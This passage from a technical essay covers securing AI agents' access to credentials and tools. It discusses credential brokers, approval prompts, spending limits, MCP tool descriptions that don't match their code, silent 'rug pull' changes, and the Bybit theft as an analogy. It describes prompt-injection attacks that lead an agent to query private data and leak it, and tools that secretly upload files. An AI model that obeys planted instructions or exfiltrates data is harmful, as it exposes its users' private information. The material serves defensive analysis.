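The company in the example could divide its secrets among four brokers, so that one break-in exposes 50 instead of 200. This doesn't help against a malicious update if all four run the same software. For keys used only for signing, threshold signing avoids storing a complete key in any one place. But most services require an ordinary token, which some program has to hold in full.

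### Questions that an outsider asks through the agent

Hiding a resource from an agent doesn't limit what its outputs reveal, and prompt injection can expose those outputs to people who have no access to the resource. Suppose an agent can ask a salary database for averages but can't see individual entries. A stranger who can't query the database could plant instructions that make the agent query it and include the results in a reply. With the right pair of averages, the stranger could calculate one person's salary.

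Per-user query limits may not stop this attack, because the queries come from a legitimate account. The owner can restrict which results can be sent in a message, as CaMeL's policies do, or make the database's answers less precise.

### Narrower authority, approval, limits and revocation

For the attacks that remain, the usual reply is to limit what the agent can do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends particular care when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An attacker who wants to steal data by injection needs all three. An ordinary mail agent has them all, so the owner has to restrict at least one:

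- **Untrusted content:** The agent reads mail only from trusted senders. An attacker who takes over a trusted sender's account can still reach it.
- **Private data:** The agent can open only part of the inbox. It can still leak that part.
- **Outside communication:** The agent sends mail only to approved recipients. It can still send them false or embarrassing messages, and one of them may be the attacker.

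Each restriction also makes the agent less useful to its owner. For example, an agent that ignores unknown senders can't answer new customers. The forum suggests granting permissions only for the current task and revoking them immediately afterward, but says this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

The owner can also approve important actions individually. This would have stopped Freysa's payment if the owner had seen the amount and the recipient. However, Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often people would approve harmful ones. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention as the number of requests grew, so they may approve a harmful one without reading it carefully.

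Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of permission requests by having a model check commands. It stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones. If 10 in every 10,000 commands went too far, it would stop about eight of them, miss two and block 40 harmless commands. This is useful against an overeager agent, but it isn't enough when a single missed command can empty an account.

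Spending limits don't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. With a limit of L dollars per day and T days before the owner notices, the loss is at most

L × T.

If Freysa's payment function had allowed at most $100 per day, the winner would have needed more than a year to take the fund. Agents can get around a per-agent limit, since 20 agents with $100 each can together spend $2,000 per day. A payment limit also doesn't prevent harm that involves no payment. Even a limit of ten emails a day, which most people would find strict, lets an agent leak a confidential contract, because that takes only one email.

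Once the owner notices an attack, revoking the agent's access stops further harm, but it can't recover a file or payment already sent. Cowork gives each session its own restricted token, which the owner can revoke without affecting the user's other access. The owner may miss the attack, though, because, as Anthropic points out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call when planted text has steered an agent into sending out data. To detect such an attack, the owner needs a record of both what the agent sent and why it made the call, such as the document it had just read.

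The final table compares each design with giving the agent a readable copy of the resource on its own machine. "Removed" assumes the design works as intended and the agent can't reach a second copy. "Created" means the design adds a component whose failure would expose the resource.

| Attack | Credential broker | Object capabilities | Data hidden from the planner | Confidential computing | Encrypted or divided data | Weights on the provider's servers |
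|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak into the agent's logs | Removed for the credential | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Removed | Removed |
| Theft by prompt injection | Removed for the credential | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Removed | Removed |
| Reuse after the session | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Reduced | Reduced |
| Harmful but permitted calls | Unchanged | Reduced | Reduced, with policy checks | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
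| Misuse by an agent with its own aims | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Reduced | Reduced |
| Reading by the host operator | Reduced if the broker runs elsewhere | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the reader runs elsewhere | Reduced | Removed with FHE, reduced with MPC | Removed for the agent's host, not the provider's |
| Compromise of the component that holds the secret | Created | Created | Created | Created, in the chip or key service | Created with MPC, if the parties collude | Created, at the provider |
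| Learning from outputs | Unchanged | Reduced if fewer operations are on offer | Reduced if answers come from a fixed list | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

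## What is lost when an agent cannot inspect what it uses?

Hiding a password costs an agent almost nothing, because no decision the agent makes depends on the password's characters. Hiding what an action will do can make the agent's judgement worthless. Suppose a user wants a private repository for payroll software, and a broker shows the agent this request before sending it to GitHub:

```
POST api.github.com/user/repos
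Authorization: [hidden]
{"name": "payroll", "private": false}
```

The agent doesn't need to see the token to notice the mistake, which would make the repository public. If the broker showed the token but hid the last line, the agent couldn't notice the mistake.

### What the Bybit signers approved

On 21 February 2025, authorised signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction whose real effect their screens did not show. The exchange kept ether in an offline wallet that required signatures from at least three people. Bybit (2025) described the transaction as a routine transfer to an online wallet, but it gave thieves control of the offline wallet, and they took 401,347 ether and other assets. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

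The theft began at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked session tokens to get past the company's login checks. They then altered the web page so it worked normally for everyone except Bybit.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) concludes that the web page the signers used probably displayed the intended transfer while it sent a different transaction to be signed. That transaction replaced the code that controlled the wallet. The signing keys stayed secret and the signatures were genuine. Requiring several signatures didn't help, because all the signers relied on the same page.

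A hardware wallet, a small device that holds a signing key, can have its own display, which a compromised web page can't alter. But the important part of this transaction was a long string of characters that few people could interpret. The clearest warning was a field containing 1 instead of 0, which meant Bybit's wallet would run another program's code with its own authority. Bybit had approved a transaction of that type in January, so even this might have looked normal. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that the last signer, chief executive Ben Zhou, admitted he had not fully checked the transaction on his device.

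The Bybit theft is only partly comparable to an agent's situation. The signers had the whole transaction and could have asked an expert to decode it, whereas an agent that calls a remote tool has no code to examine. But software can decode such a string easily, so an agent that received the full transaction might have noticed the substitution more reliably than a person. The thieves also deceived Bybit deliberately, while many tools mislead agents by accident.

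### Descriptions that don't match the code

An MCP tool has a name, a list of the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language. The model chooses tools from this information and can't read their code. In *MCPXKIT* (2025), attacks in which a tool's description claimed it was the best option succeeded more than 70% of the time.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tool descriptions are wrong. The researchers collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and had a language model compare each description with the code. The model found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description at all.

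| What the description led the agent to expect | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user explicitly approves it | Submitted the order without asking |
| Converts a PDF file on the user's own machine | Uploaded the file to an outside service |
| Repeats a message | Repeated the message and added a secret key |
| Gives local weather forecasts | Looked up exchange rates |

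An agent might notice getting exchange rates instead of a forecast. It would probably not notice the upload, because the converted text would look as expected. The tool that repeats messages is a particular problem for anyone who uses a broker, because it puts a secret into the agent's context by another route.

Shi and colleagues attribute many mismatches to ordinary causes, such as descriptions that weren't updated when the code changed. The most common type, at 35.4%, was a description of features the code didn't have. About a quarter were undisclosed side effects. About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so choosing developers carefully could avoid many of them.

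### Tools that change after approval

An owner who checks a tool before approving it learns only what it did at the time. Anthropic therefore distinguishes between local and remote tools. The owner of a local tool can read its code and keep using the same version. The operator of a remote tool can change it at any time, so the owner's original approval may no longer apply. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, calls such a change a "rug pull" when it is harmful, and notes that current MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

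*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed silently, for example by rewriting a description while keeping every identifier the same. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, and a scan of 14,353 servers found no openly malicious instructions in tool descriptions. But neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show when they change.

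Most servers are more stable than the 40.6% suggests. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that 75.2% of the registry's servers did not change over 89 days. Kraishan's data imply similar stability, since 4,547 servers, about 21% of the registry, had changed what they advertised in any way.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of the GitHub MCP Server that both accept a request to create a repository that specifies only a name. Version 1.4.0 makes the repository private, while version 1.3.0 makes it public. If an operator rolled back to 1.3.0 during a session, an agent relying on the private default would publish its user's code. The agent can avoid this by always explicitly requesting a private repository, which worked in both versions.

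A tool's behaviour can change even when its version is fixed. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools with fixed versions over eleven weeks, and seven began to respond differently. Three were weather tools whose content had been updated, and one recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three changed their error messages after they were reinstalled, because the version of a library they depended on had not been fixed. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice. An owner who wants a local tool to stay the same also has to fix the versions of its libraries and check whether it gets its answers from a remote service.

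### Failures the agent can't diagnose

When a hidden component fails, the agent often can't tell why. The misconfigured Corvic connector sent a valid key in the wrong place, but an agent that sees only a rejected request might conclude that the key had expired. To help, the broker can report where it put the key and what error the service returned, without revealing the key itself.

Wrong answers are harder to deal with because nothing appears to fail. Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks and replaced its tools with altered versions. The agent received wrong values in 93 of the 1,476 calls the researchers could check. These affected 15 of the 16 tasks, but the benchmark still scored every task as a success.

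Agents may also give too much weight to what tools return. In an artificial assignment task from *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code arrived as a tool result. It did so in none of the 22 scorable trials where the same claim appeared as an earlier assistant statement.

### What overseers lose

Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for it. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so a customer's security team could tell from this software that the virtual machine was running, but not what happened inside it.

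Anthropic responded by letting administrators export logs of Cowork's activity, but it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A security team that reads a log an hour after a theft can work out what happened, but too late to prevent it. The team also sees only the events Anthropic chooses to record, whereas with its own monitoring software, the team could decide what to look for.

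Anthropic later moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. Administrators now have to decide which of these servers to trust, as they would with any other program on the computer.

Stronger forms of hiding have the same conflict. A trusted execution environment hides memory from the cloud operator in case the operator is dishonest, so an honest operator can't search that memory for an intruder. A provider that runs a model on encrypted prompts can't check them for misuse.

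### Signed descriptions and trial runs

A developer can sign a tool's description so that the agent's software can verify who wrote it and reject an altered copy. The signature prevents an outsider from replacing the description after approval, but it doesn't make the description true. Every mismatched description that Shi and colleagues found could have had a valid signature.

Signatures on descriptions also miss changes that affect only the code. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 of the database tool DBHub could carry out a request that changed a database, while version 0.22.6 refused the same request. A signature on the code, or attestation of the running program, would reveal that the code had changed, but someone would still have to find out what the change does.

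Kraishan recommends that the registry record every version of a tool's definition and that users have to consent again when a server moves to another host. This would make the 370 moves visible. But if most moves are harmless, users may get into the habit of approving them all.

Trial runs test what a tool does. Anthropic advises running remote tools from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first, in an environment where a malicious tool can do little damage. A trial run would quickly expose the weather tool that returns exchange rates, but not a tool that changes the following week.

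ProbeID, the system built by Chen and colleagues, therefore repeats the trials. It records a trusted tool's answers to as many as 512 test inputs, later repeats a secret selection of them, and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much. If an altered tool gives different answers on a fraction φ of inputs, the chance that m random tests reveal it is

1 − (1 − φ)^m.

With φ = 5%, 64 tests have about a 96% chance of finding a difference.

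In the experiment with 16 tasks, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks affected by wrong values from 15 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools that always passed their tests. One tool's test inputs never reached the part that had changed, and the other accepted only seven distinct test inputs. Repeating the tests more often would not have helped with either tool.

Trial runs have other limits. A tool can detect test data and misbehave only on real data. It can also return correct answers while sending a copy of its input elsewhere. Testing also runs the tool, so an owner needs a simulated account to test a payment tool safely.

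### Previews, logs and independent inspection

A readable preview lets an agent or a person judge an action before it happens. The preview is reliable only if the component that will carry out the action generates it from the exact request. Bybit's signers used a web page that displayed one transaction and submitted another, so its preview was unreliable.

Rivas and colleagues point out that the wallet's format for readable messages couldn't explain an operation nested inside another. They suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that only made transfers, whose messages would have been easier to read. Likewise, an agent's broker can fully describe "push branch fix-17 to the payroll repository" in one line, but no short preview can describe everything a long script might do. A narrow operation is therefore easier to check as well as less dangerous. But a preview only helps if somebody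 reads it, and it can't show what a remote service will do with a request.

A broker can also log each request, with the secret removed, on a machine that neither the agent nor the tool can alter. With such a log, investigators don't have to rely on the agent's own account, and they would have quickly found the cause of the Corvic failure. However, the log covers only traffic that passes through the broker. If a PDF converter runs on a remote server and sends the file to another company, the log shows only the original request.

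Logs also come too late to stop an attack. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they enter the model's context, although this adds delay and misses some attacks. A small, fast model can do the inspection.

The most thorough remedy is for a separate party to read the tool's code and give the agent a verdict. The developer can then keep the code confidential from the agent. In a hand-checked sample, the checker built by Shi and colleagues found 192 of 197 mismatches, while two security scanners designed for other purposes found 50 and 21.

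The sample makes the checker look better than it is, because the checker had already flagged half of the 400 tools in it. Among the 200 tools it had passed, it missed five mismatches. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 among the 15,123 tools it passed in the full study and found roughly 83% of all mismatches, rather than the 97% it found in the sample. The checker is still useful, but five misses are too few for a precise estimate.

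An inspector also needs the code the server runs. Kraishan could get source code for only 66% of the servers in the registry, and the operator of a remote server can publish one program and run another. Attestation can rule out this mismatch if it proves that the server is running the exact program the inspector approved.

An independent check can also cover a single action. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service at Bybit could have checked each transaction against fixed rules. Bybit already had an automated system to detect suspicious withdrawals, but according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, such systems can miss a transaction that looks normal because the attacker obtained its approval by deception. A rule that allowed only ordinary transfers to Bybit's own online wallet would have blocked the theft transaction. Bybit would have needed an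 exception for transactions like the one in January, and the service would have had to check the data sent for signing instead of what the web page displayed.
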